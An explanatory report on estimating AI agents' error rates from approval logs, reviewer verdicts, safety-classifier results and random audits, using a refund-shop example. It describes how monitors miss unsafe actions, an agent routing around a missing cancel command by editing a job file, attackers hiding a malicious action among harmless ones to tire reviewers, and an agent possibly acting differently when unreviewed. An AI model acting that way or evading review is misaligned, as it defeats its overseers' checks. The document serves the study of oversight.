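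Pessimism leads to some unnecessary reviews, and evidence can build up more slowly for a good model than for a bad one. Halfway through the runs on school maths problems, KL-PBD had collected 9,901 expert checks for a weaker model but only 2,649 for a stronger one, because it referred fewer of the stronger model's answers. Having fewer checks made the bounds looser, so KL-PBD kept referring some answers that the ideal policy would have accepted.

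A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes fixed accuracies and an expert who is always right. Once the bound for a confidence level is safely above the threshold, KL-PBD stops collecting labels there too, and it never gives old labels less weight. It would protect the shop from freeing a class that was at 6% all along, but not from a class that rose from 2% to 6% after the shop freed it.

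Pessimism can also fail when classes compete for the same reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms that send some posts to human moderators. Facebook, for example, reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers. The paper analyses a rule that assigns each type of post the highest plausible value of a review. In its example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but a video stays up for only 1/96 as long as a text post. A wrong decision about a video therefore does less damage, so the rule lets only a short queue of videos form. The moderators always work on the longer queue, so they never review the videos.

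Lykouris and Weng prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/T over T periods, moderators never review a single video. With no data on videos, the system estimates their expected harm as zero and leaves all of them online. The rule values a review only by the error it may prevent in the current post, and ignores what the verdict would reveal about later posts of the same type. Their remedy is a separate queue that holds one post at a time, of a type the system can't yet classify with confidence, and moderators take from this queue first. An agent that makes many small edits and a few expensive purchases could easily need a similar queue, since busy staff will always look at the purchases.

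### A gate that learns from approvals

In the methods so far, an expert's check reveals whether an answer or a post was right. Most approval gates can learn only from the supervisor's verdicts, and supervisors change their minds. Ou (2026) simulated such a gate in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*. The gate estimates the probability that the supervisor would approve each proposed action. Like the shop's gate, it uses two thresholds to decide whether to run the action, block it or send it to the supervisor, but it also updates its estimates after each verdict. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar values. If the supervisor lets the agent write to one folder, the estimate for a similar folder also rises.

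No public dataset follows one supervisor's decisions over time, so Ou simulated a supervisor. The actions combine 18 tools, 8 levels of sensitivity and 7 kinds of task. The supervisor becomes more permissive as trust builds, abruptly loses that trust after 750 decisions, and vetoes actions that are both irreversible and sensitive while trust is low. The gate cannot directly observe the trust or the veto. Each run had 1,500 decisions. Ou trained the gate on the first 560, used the next 490 to set its thresholds with a cap on wrongly allowed actions, and tested it on the last 450 with those thresholds fixed. Ou repeated this with six random seeds.

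In the middle phase, the gate decided 68% of actions without the supervisor. Its accuracy on these decisions was 97.3%, and its false-allow rate was 2.4%. Accuracy here means agreement with what the artificial supervisor would have wanted, since the simulation contains no outcomes. Ou tuned the thresholds in this phase, so the last phase is the cleaner test. There the gate had 99.7% accuracy and a false-allow rate of 0.3%. Over the two phases, it needed 508 verdicts instead of 940. A simpler gate that learned about each tool separately decided every action itself in the middle phase, with 69% accuracy. Its false-allow rate was only 2.7%, so most of its errors must have been blocking actions that the supervisor would have approved.

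Ou then tested whether a gate learns better when the supervisor is questioned only about uncertain cases, and found no clear advantage over questions about random cases. With the same number of questions, the gate classified 76.5% of actions correctly when the questions were about uncertain cases and 78.4% when they were about random ones, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This is surprising, because uncertain cases seem like the obvious ones to ask a supervisor about.

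According to Ou, once the gate is confident about a kind of action, it never requests a verdict on it again. If the supervisor's tolerance for that action changes, no new verdict records the change. The gate gives older verdicts less weight, but Ou says this alone doesn't trigger new requests.

But changing tolerance can't be the whole explanation. In a second comparison with five seeds, Ou removed the abrupt loss of trust, and random questions still did better, by 83.9% to 80.6%. With the loss of trust included, the lead was only 76.2% to 75.8%. A gate can also become confident too early from a few unrepresentative verdicts, which would hurt its performance even if the supervisor never changed. Random questions protect against both problems because some of them are about actions on which the gate is already confident.

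The good results in the last phase may also depend on how the artificial supervisor changes. Its trust collapses for all actions at once, so new refusals of uncertain actions lower the estimates for similar settled ones. If a real agent became worse only at actions its gate had classed as settled, there would be no new refusals to lower those estimates.

### Retraining on what is left

When conditions change, teams often retrain a model on recent records. Stripe and Pinterest have both had to deal with records whose labels were determined by earlier filters. Performative prediction is the study of changes that a model itself causes. For example, a bank that publishes a lending rule will soon receive applications from people who have adapted to it. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the population it produces. Repeated retraining leads to such a model under certain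 conditions on how strongly people react.

That result assumes that the bank learns how every application would have turned out. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a very small example to show how badly retraining can go when the bank learns only about the loans it granted. Nobody in the example reacts to the model, so the harm comes entirely from the missing labels.

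Applicants come in two types, with x = −1 for 90% of them and x = 1 for the other 10%, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has a single parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B. It estimates the probability of repayment as

$$\sigma(\theta x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}$$

and the bank lends if θx is at least 0. When θ is 0, everyone gets an estimate of 50%. A higher θ raises the estimate for the 10% and lowers it for the 90%. With complete data, the best available value is θ = 0, because any increase makes the model worse for nine people out of ten:

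$$J(\theta) = 0.9\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta}), \qquad J'(\theta) = \sigma(\theta) - 0.1 > 0$$

But if the bank starts with any θ above 0, it lends only to the 10% and sees only their repayments. A higher θ always fits those records better, so retraining raises it all the way to B. If B is 4, the model fits the recorded loans almost perfectly but gives the other 90% of applicants a 1.8% chance of repaying, although all of them would have repaid.

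With an approval gate, the missing verdicts are instead for the actions that the gate lets through. If the shop retrained its risk model only on the 1,000 refunds that staff still review, which are the riskiest tenth, the new model would have to extrapolate to the other 9,000. A good fit to the reviewed refunds would be no reason to trust its predictions for the rest.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assigning a range to each missing label and retraining to minimise the worst case within those ranges. They prove that each retraining step then stays within a fixed distance of the step that complete labels would have produced, and that narrower ranges reduce this distance. In a simulated lending market, the method's results came close to those of retraining with all labels. However, any range narrower than 0% to 100% requires assumptions, and the full range gives the weakest guarantee.

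### What makes an old record stale

Even a large and unbiased record describes the agent that produced it, doing the work it did then. The agent can change without anyone at the shop touching it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes made its coding agent worse for some users in March and April 2026:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to make the agent faster. It reversed this on April 7.
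- On March 26, it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the agent lost its earlier reasoning on every turn from then on, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

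None of these changes involved permissions, and two of them affected users who had kept the same model and settings. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of automated tests. If the refund agent had such a bug for 15 days, a version of the agent that staff had never reviewed would issue about 1,500 refunds in the manager's class.

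Sometimes a different model does part of the work. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints from Reddit users that Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expect, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Such posts are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they point to a gap in many approval records. A verdict on "the agent" is hard to interpret later if the log doesn't include the model, prompt and tools behind each proposal. A new tool can matter as much as a new model. If the refund agent gains access to the courier's tracking data, it may stop making its earlier mistakes but make new ones when that data is wrong.

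The work can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the manager's class contains refunds for lost parcels, of which the agent gets 1% wrong, and refunds for warranty claims, of which it gets 11% wrong. If 90% of the refunds are for lost parcels, the error rate of the class is 2%. If staff come to trust the agent and route more warranty claims to it, until these claims make up half of the class, the error rate rises to 6%, even though the agent is as accurate on each kind of refund as before.

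Some evidence suggests that people give agents harder work over time. In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic gives more ambitious tasks as one possible reason. It also found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks on its public interface for developers, but in only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. If this pattern is general, approval records contain the fewest verdicts on complex tasks, where people need them most.

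Expanding an agent's autonomy gives attackers a reason to change the mix of cases it receives. While staff checked every refund that scored between 0.3 and 0.6, a false claim in that range would probably fail. Once those refunds run unreviewed, fraudsters can learn from each successful claim what gets through, and about 120 extra false claims a month would be enough to raise the error rate from 2% to nearly 6%. The old approval record doesn't show this risk because staff collected it when such fraud was unprofitable.

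An agent that can detect whether anyone will review an action might behave differently when nobody will. In that case, even a recent record of reviewed actions would not show how the agent acts without review.

### Interruptions, complaints and incidents

With no verdicts, an organisation still has other signs of trouble. People interrupt the agent, customers complain, and now and then something goes badly enough wrong that someone writes a report. All of these depend on more than the error rate. If e is the error rate, n the chance that somebody notices an error, p the chance that this person reacts, and b the rate of reactions that have nothing to do with errors, then

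$$\text{signal rate} = e \cdot n \cdot p + b$$

Removing review usually lowers n. Suppose developers watch 60% of a coding agent's turns and interrupt half of the watched turns that contain errors. If 4% of all turns contain errors, developers interrupt 1.2% of turns for errors. If they later watch only 20% of turns and the error rate has tripled to 12%, they still interrupt 1.2% of turns for errors.

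The other term, b, is large for interruptions. Besides the slow responses and finished tasks mentioned earlier, Anthropic found that 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and 5% from users who had changed their minds about the task. Interruptions are still useful when someone reads the reasons, because a sudden rise in corrections is hard to dismiss. But they happen only when a person is watching, so there are none for a refund that runs unwatched in half a second.

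An agent's requests for help can still provide evidence after people stop reviewing its actions. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. A rise in these questions could indicate that the work has become harder, but it would not reveal mistakes the agent makes confidently. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

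Complaints did lead Anthropic to fix Claude Code, but this took weeks. Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples, and its internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. It began to investigate in early March and had fixed all three problems only by April 20. It found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, partly because each change affected different users at different times.

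Many of these users were also well placed to complain, because they were developers who read the agent's output as it appeared. In automated pipelines, by contrast, a drop in quality stays "silent until 3 tasks downstream", according to a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ. The shop would learn even less from complaints, because they would come mainly from customers who were wrongly refused refunds. Complaints could even fall as the agent became too generous.

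Incidents are the most serious signal and the rarest. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People can often correct other mistakes without filing an incident report. Suppose one wrong refund in 200 leads to an incident, for example because an accountant finds a pattern of fraud. The shop should then expect 0.3 incidents a month from the unreviewed refunds if 2% of them are wrong, and 0.9 if 6% are. If incidents occur independently, the chance of a month without any is 74% at the lower error rate and 41% at the higher one, so one such month is weak evidence of which rate is correct. Three months without incidents are better evidence, because the chances are then 41% and 7%, but at the higher rate the shop would have paid 540 wrong refunds by then.

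## Does an approval show that the action was right?

The refund example has mostly assumed that staff never make a mistake, but real reviewers approve some wrong actions and reject some right ones. Even a record with a verdict on every action can therefore give the wrong error rate. How far off that rate is depends on the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject) and the false-rejection rate (the share of right proposals that they reject), and an approval log contains neither.

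### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

Anthropic measured a catch rate in a coding study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never caused anything dangerous to run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

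Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The classifier model that checks actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to ordinary users. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so they may have clicked faster than a developer whose own files are at risk, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, because each tester saw only one swapped command. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even if the true catch rate were three times as high, people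 would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

The experiment covered only clearly dangerous commands. An incorrect refund looks much like a correct one, so a reviewer could easily do worse with refunds. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, and a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every harmful command. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the harmful commands through.

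Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants denied 60% of these and about 6% of the actions that the task required. The catch rate was 79% for a public post about the user's travels, but only 12% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

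Participants in Yan's study saw few prompts, and they should have denied more than a third of the actions. In real use, bad proposals are probably much rarer, which may make people check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar effect on an AI reviewer that could look up figures in a company's accounts before it judged a draft. When the experimenters told it the true error rate, it looked up fewer figures if errors were rare, and at an error rate of 2% it looked up none in three out of four cases. A busy person has the same reason to skip checks that rarely find anything, though the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

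In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task, so they don't accept everything it proposes. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single commands are probably harmless, so we can't tell from this difference how carefully people read the prompts.

### What error rate lies behind 3% rejections?

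Let e be the true error rate, s the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate. The rejection rate r includes wrong proposals that reviewers caught and right proposals that they rejected by mistake:

$$r = e\,s + (1-e)\,f$$

Solving for e gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$e = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

With 3% rejections, a catch rate of 13.6% and no false rejections, the error rate is 0.03/0.136, or 22%. It is hard to believe that more than a fifth of Claude Code's commands are dangerous. More likely, many of the rejected commands were harmless and the user just wanted something else. Even a few such rejections change the answer a great deal:

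| False-rejection rate | Error rate if reviewers catch 13.6% | If they catch 50% | If they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 15.9% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 8.6% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction gives an impossible, negative error rate if the assumed false-rejection rate is higher than the observed rejection rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants using a conventional approval prompt rejected 45% of unsafe proposals and 8.3% of legitimate ones. Combining those rates with an observed rejection rate of 3% gives an error rate of −14.5%. Half of the proposals in that study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to reject freely, and their rejection rates evidently don't apply to users who reject only 3% of prompts.

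The formula also becomes unreliable when s is close to f, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every uncertainty. If s is 13.6% and f is zero, an uncertainty of one percentage point in the rejection rate becomes more than seven points in the error rate. If s equals f, reviewers reject right and wrong proposals equally often, so their decisions provide no information about errors and the formula divides by zero. The rates must also hold for the class of actions in question. Yan's average of 60% would be badly wrong for either the public post or the call to the airport.

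Suppose the shop's staff never reject a correct refund but catch only half of the wrong ones. Their 60 rejections in the manager's class then mean that 120 of the 3,000 refunds are wrong, an error rate of 4% instead of 2%. The shop already pays the 60 that staff miss, so ending review would add only the 60 they catch, the same extra cost as before. The missed errors don't affect the choice between this review and no review, but they matter if the manager wants to claim that the agent is right 98% of the time, or if the shop could adopt a better review process.

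### Do reviewers become less careful?

In the formula, rejections fall when the agent makes fewer errors or when reviewers catch fewer of them, so a rising approval rate could have either cause. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public GitHub projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

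Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. But they didn't measure code quality, and better code would also receive more approvals and fewer comments. The best evidence against better code as the explanation is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, while improvements in the agents should have raised approval over time. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, which suggests that reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but this would also be expected if only the agents had improved.

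Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could affect a gate. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

$$\text{reliability after } \ell \text{ reviews} = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them chosen to be difficult, and used a language model to score their risk. When the gate sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, because the reviewer was less tired. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the gate sent 88%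 of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to make the attack succeed 40% of the time.

These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, not from observations of reviewers. The decline in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the curve's direction, but those testers started at about 17%, not 100%. If fatigue works roughly this way, staff who review 1,000 refunds a month instead of 4,000 may catch more of the wrong ones, a benefit of expansion that the approval record doesn't show. A rise in rejections after the expansion could then come from better reviewing as well as from riskier cases.

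### When reviewers disagree about what is wrong

The correction for reviewer error assumes that each action is either right or wrong. Turan tested how far reviewers agree on this by having three language-model personas, rather than people, label the same 125 actions as safe, in need of approval or to be blocked. One persona was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45.

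Real people might agree with each other more or less than the personas did, and some of the personas' disagreement was built in because they were meant to have different attitudes to risk. But the problem also occurs outside simulations. In Yan's study, 30 of 34 people approved the call to the airport. The study counted those approvals as failures because the user hadn't asked for the call, but some participants may have thought it was a good idea.

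An organisation therefore has to define an error before it can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. "The shop did not owe the customer the money" is a usable definition because someone can check it against the courier's records. Defining an error as an "unreasonable" refund would not work, because a strict and a lenient reviewer would produce different error rates for the same refunds.

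### AI reviewers make mistakes too

Replacing people with a classifier avoids fatigue, but the classifier's verdicts need the same correction. Its catch rate is easier to measure than a person's because anyone with access can run it on thousands of test cases. But the published results for Claude Code's classifier vary greatly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from employees' normal work. Later, the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Across Apollo's test sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as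 the miss rate on real traffic.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test from April 2026 in which an agent received 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. Many of the requests were vague about what the agent was allowed to touch, and permitted and forbidden targets had similar names. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through.

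Of those 115 actions, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it could edit the file that listed the jobs instead. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did check, and wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

| Test cases | Share missed |
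|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| 91 unsafe actions that the classifier checked in the stress test | 70.3% |
| All 142 unsafe actions in the stress test | 81.0% |

Part of the variation comes from changes to the classifier between tests, and part from chance. With only 52 real cases, for instance, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But the biggest differences probably come from the cases themselves. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.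 The stress test was designed to produce this kind of doubtful permission, while a clearly dangerous command swapped into a prompt at least doesn't look like something the user requested. Ji and colleagues say their figures don't contradict the 17%, because the workload is so different.

OpenAI's second agent for Codex shows similar variation. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping and 99.3% of attacks through planted instructions. The 99.3% figure covers attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although researchers often agreed with the agent that the additional cases it allowed were not serious enough to deny.

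Choosing the wrong miss rate can change a decision. Suppose a classifier blocks 1% of an agent's actions overall and 0.4% of the safe ones. With a miss rate of 5.7%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.6%. With 70.3%, it gives 2.0%, more than three times as high. The shop can't tell from a published miss rate which is closer for its refunds, so it would need people to check a sample of its own cases.

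### How to get better audit verdicts

Someone who approves a prompt in the middle of other work mainly wants to get on with that work. An auditor's job is to find out how many actions were wrong, and the organisation can set up the review for that purpose.

Auditors need enough information to recognise an error. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an accountant only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and then asks to send the file to the accountant. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only this last step hides the violation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports it examined. For example, a prompt may show the command "python3 setup.py" but not what the script will do to the user's files.

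Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each kind:

| Prompt | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

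Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Whether organising those facts helped further is uncertain. The adjusted difference was a 7.9-percentage-point improvement, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Better prompts also took about twice as long to answer and led people to reject more legitimate proposals. The extra time is manageable for an audit of a few hundred actions.

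Even with a clearer display, a reviewer's confidence can be misplaced. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned view of its steps, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Visible outcomes help more. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail but often missed defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. An auditor who looks at a refund three weeks later can see whether the parcel arrived, which the staff member who approved the refund could not. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect during review, after review or only once the work is in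 use. The number found after review is a minimum for the number that reviewers missed.

Auditors also shouldn't see the gate's risk score or the first reviewer's verdict, because either could influence their judgment. Where possible, they shouldn't know whether a person or an agent did the work. By June 2025, the reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than people's changes in the same projects. Hiding who wrote the code would help show whether the code itself or the reviewers' expectations caused that gap.

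A second reader catches some of what the first one misses, unless both miss the same things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so combining the systems may also produce many more of them.

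In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, a second reader would have stopped very few more commands. The classifier alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier and the testers together stopped 943.

The errors that one reader catches can also be used to estimate the other reader's catch rate when nobody knows the true number of errors. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers rejected, which suggests a catch rate of 96%, but its actual catch rate was 89%. The estimate is too high because the commands that people noticed were also easier for the classifier to catch. This method overestimates catch rates whenever the two readers tend to miss the same errors.

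A seeded test measures the catch rate directly by planting proposals that are known to be wrong. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite two precedents in the United States. Airport security projects images of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows. According to the paper, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review alerts from AI companies' monitoring systems.

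*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends that banks use such tests when classifying an agent. The bank would occasionally plant incorrect but harmless proposals and intercept any that reviewers approve. It would also check how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers turn out to be approving by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

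If the shop planted 100 wrong refunds in the manager's class and staff rejected 70, that would suggest they catch about 70% of wrong refunds. The 2% rejection rate on real refunds would imply an error rate of 2.9%, or between 2.6% and 3.3% allowing for the uncertainty from planting only 100 cases. This assumes that staff rejected no correct refunds, which the shop can test by having a second person investigate the 60 real refunds that staff rejected.

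The planted refunds have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because obvious fakes would make the catch rate look too high. The rate would also look too high if staff suspected a test and read more carefully than usual. Planting many errors could have the same effect, because staff who often find errors have more reason to look for them. The shop could spread the 100 cases over several months and base them on wrong refunds that earlier reviewers had approved.

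## How does reviewing a random share of actions restore the evidence?

After the manager's expansion, 9,000 refunds a month run without review, so the shop gets no verdicts on them. Suppose the software picks 5% of these refunds at random for staff to check. At two minutes each, the 450 monthly reviews take 15 hours and cost 600 dollars. About 150 of them fall in the class that the expansion freed from review. If staff find 3 wrong refunds there, the whole class contains about 60, because staff check one refund in 20. If the error rate in that class later rises from 2% to 6%, staff will find about 9 wrong refunds a month instead of 3.

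The other 300 reviews cover refunds that score below 0.3, which nobody at the shop had ever reviewed. Staff will find one or two errors among the 300 if 0.5% of these refunds are wrong, and about 24 if 8% are wrong.

### Why the draw removes the bias

Let $\pi_i$ be the review probability of action i, the known chance, fixed before the draw, that a person reviews it. $R_i$ is 1 if the draw picks the action and 0 if not, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the action was wrong. The estimated error rate for n actions is

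$$\hat e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i\,Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

This is inverse probability weighting again, but here the shop chooses the review probabilities, whereas an analyst of old records has to estimate them. A wrong refund with a 5% chance of review adds 20 to the sum if it is reviewed and 0 if it isn't, so on average it adds 1, as one error should. A correct refund always adds 0. Because this holds for each refund separately, the estimated total number of errors is correct on average, whatever kind of refund the errors are concentrated in and however poor the risk score is.

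The two conditions that caused trouble earlier now hold by design. Labels are missing at random because the choice of which refunds to review doesn't depend on anything about the refund, and there is overlap because every refund has some chance of review. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend random human audits as the default because their validity depends on a procedure that the evaluator controls. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all possible random samples. In any single month, staff could easily find 1 error or 6 in the freed class instead of 3, so sample size still matters.

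One estimate can combine actions with different review probabilities. Staff still review all 1,000 refunds that score above 0.6, so each has a review probability and a weight of 1. If staff find 140 errors there, plus 3 in the freed class and 2 among the low scores, each with a weight of 20, the estimate is 140 + 60 + 40 = 240 errors in 10,000 refunds, or 2.4%. Without the weights, it would be 145 errors in 1,450 reviews, or 10%.

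More reviews at the same rates wouldn't correct that 10%. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that when a score influences which cases people audit, a plain average of the audited cases can settle on a wrong value even as the number of audits goes to infinity. They correct the average using logged audit probabilities and set a minimum probability so that no segment goes entirely without audits.

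The shop can also use a model's predictions without having to trust them. Let $m_i$ be the predicted chance that refund i is wrong. The estimate then starts from the predictions and uses the reviewed cases to correct them:

$$\hat e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

Suppose the model gives every refund in the freed class a 1% chance of being wrong. It then predicts 30 errors in all 3,000 refunds and 1.5 in the 150 that staff review. Staff find 3, which is 1.5 more than predicted. Each reviewed refund represents 20, so the correction adds 20 × 1.5 = 30 errors to the predicted 30, and the estimate is again 60. The estimate is more precise if the model can tell risky refunds from safe ones, and less precise if the model is useless. Even a useless model doesn't bias the estimate, as long as nobody fits the model to the same verdicts that correct it.

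Ameur and colleagues compared this estimator with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a reviewer's verdicts by one fixed catch rate and one fixed false-rejection rate. Their partly synthetic test used four agents and an AI judge whose accuracy depended on what an agent had done. The fixed correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, even though its error rates were exact for the cases used to measure them. It never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs. With random human audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

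Random selection doesn't correct the reviewers' own mistakes, so the shop still has to allow for errors that its auditors miss.

### Who makes the draw?

Telling an agent to send 1% of its actions to a person at random may not produce a random 1% sample. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave four language models this kind of instruction for customer requests. Three of them selected between zero and four requests out of 1,008. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, selected 9 in one batch of 1,008 and 17 in another, but all 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range.

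An audit like this selects a believable share of requests but has almost no value as a random sample. An analyst would give each reviewed request a weight of 100, when the real probability of selection was close to 1 for a few requests and close to 0 for the rest. Anyone who could influence the identifiers could avoid review. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models not to use any field of the request, the models selected nothing. When each request came with a random number, the models followed it in 383 of 384 answers. So ordinary code should generate the number, and neither the agent nor the customer should be able to see or influence it beforehand.

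Much of what organisations call sampling isn't random either. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them, which the report estimates is at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity. Reviewing flagged transcripts is a good way to find incidents, since a random 50 would probably contain none. But it can't show how much the monitors miss, because a transcript without a flag has no chance of review.

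### Before or after the action runs?

Staff can check the sampled refunds before or after the money goes out. In holdout review, the software holds a random share of otherwise auto-approved actions until a person decides. In a random audit, the actions run first and someone reviews a random share later.

| | Holdout review | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from sampled errors | The reviewer can prevent it | It has happened, though some of it is reversible |
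| Label | A verdict, and an outcome only after approval | A judgment made with the outcome in view |
| Delay for the customer | Sampled refunds wait | None |
| Delay for the evidence | Minutes or hours | Until the outcome is clear, often weeks |
| Main cost | Staff time and waiting | Staff time and the errors that run |
| Can the reviewer tell? | Not if sampled cases join the normal queue | Yes |
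| Can the agent tell? | Possibly, because it has to wait | Not if the draw comes after the action |

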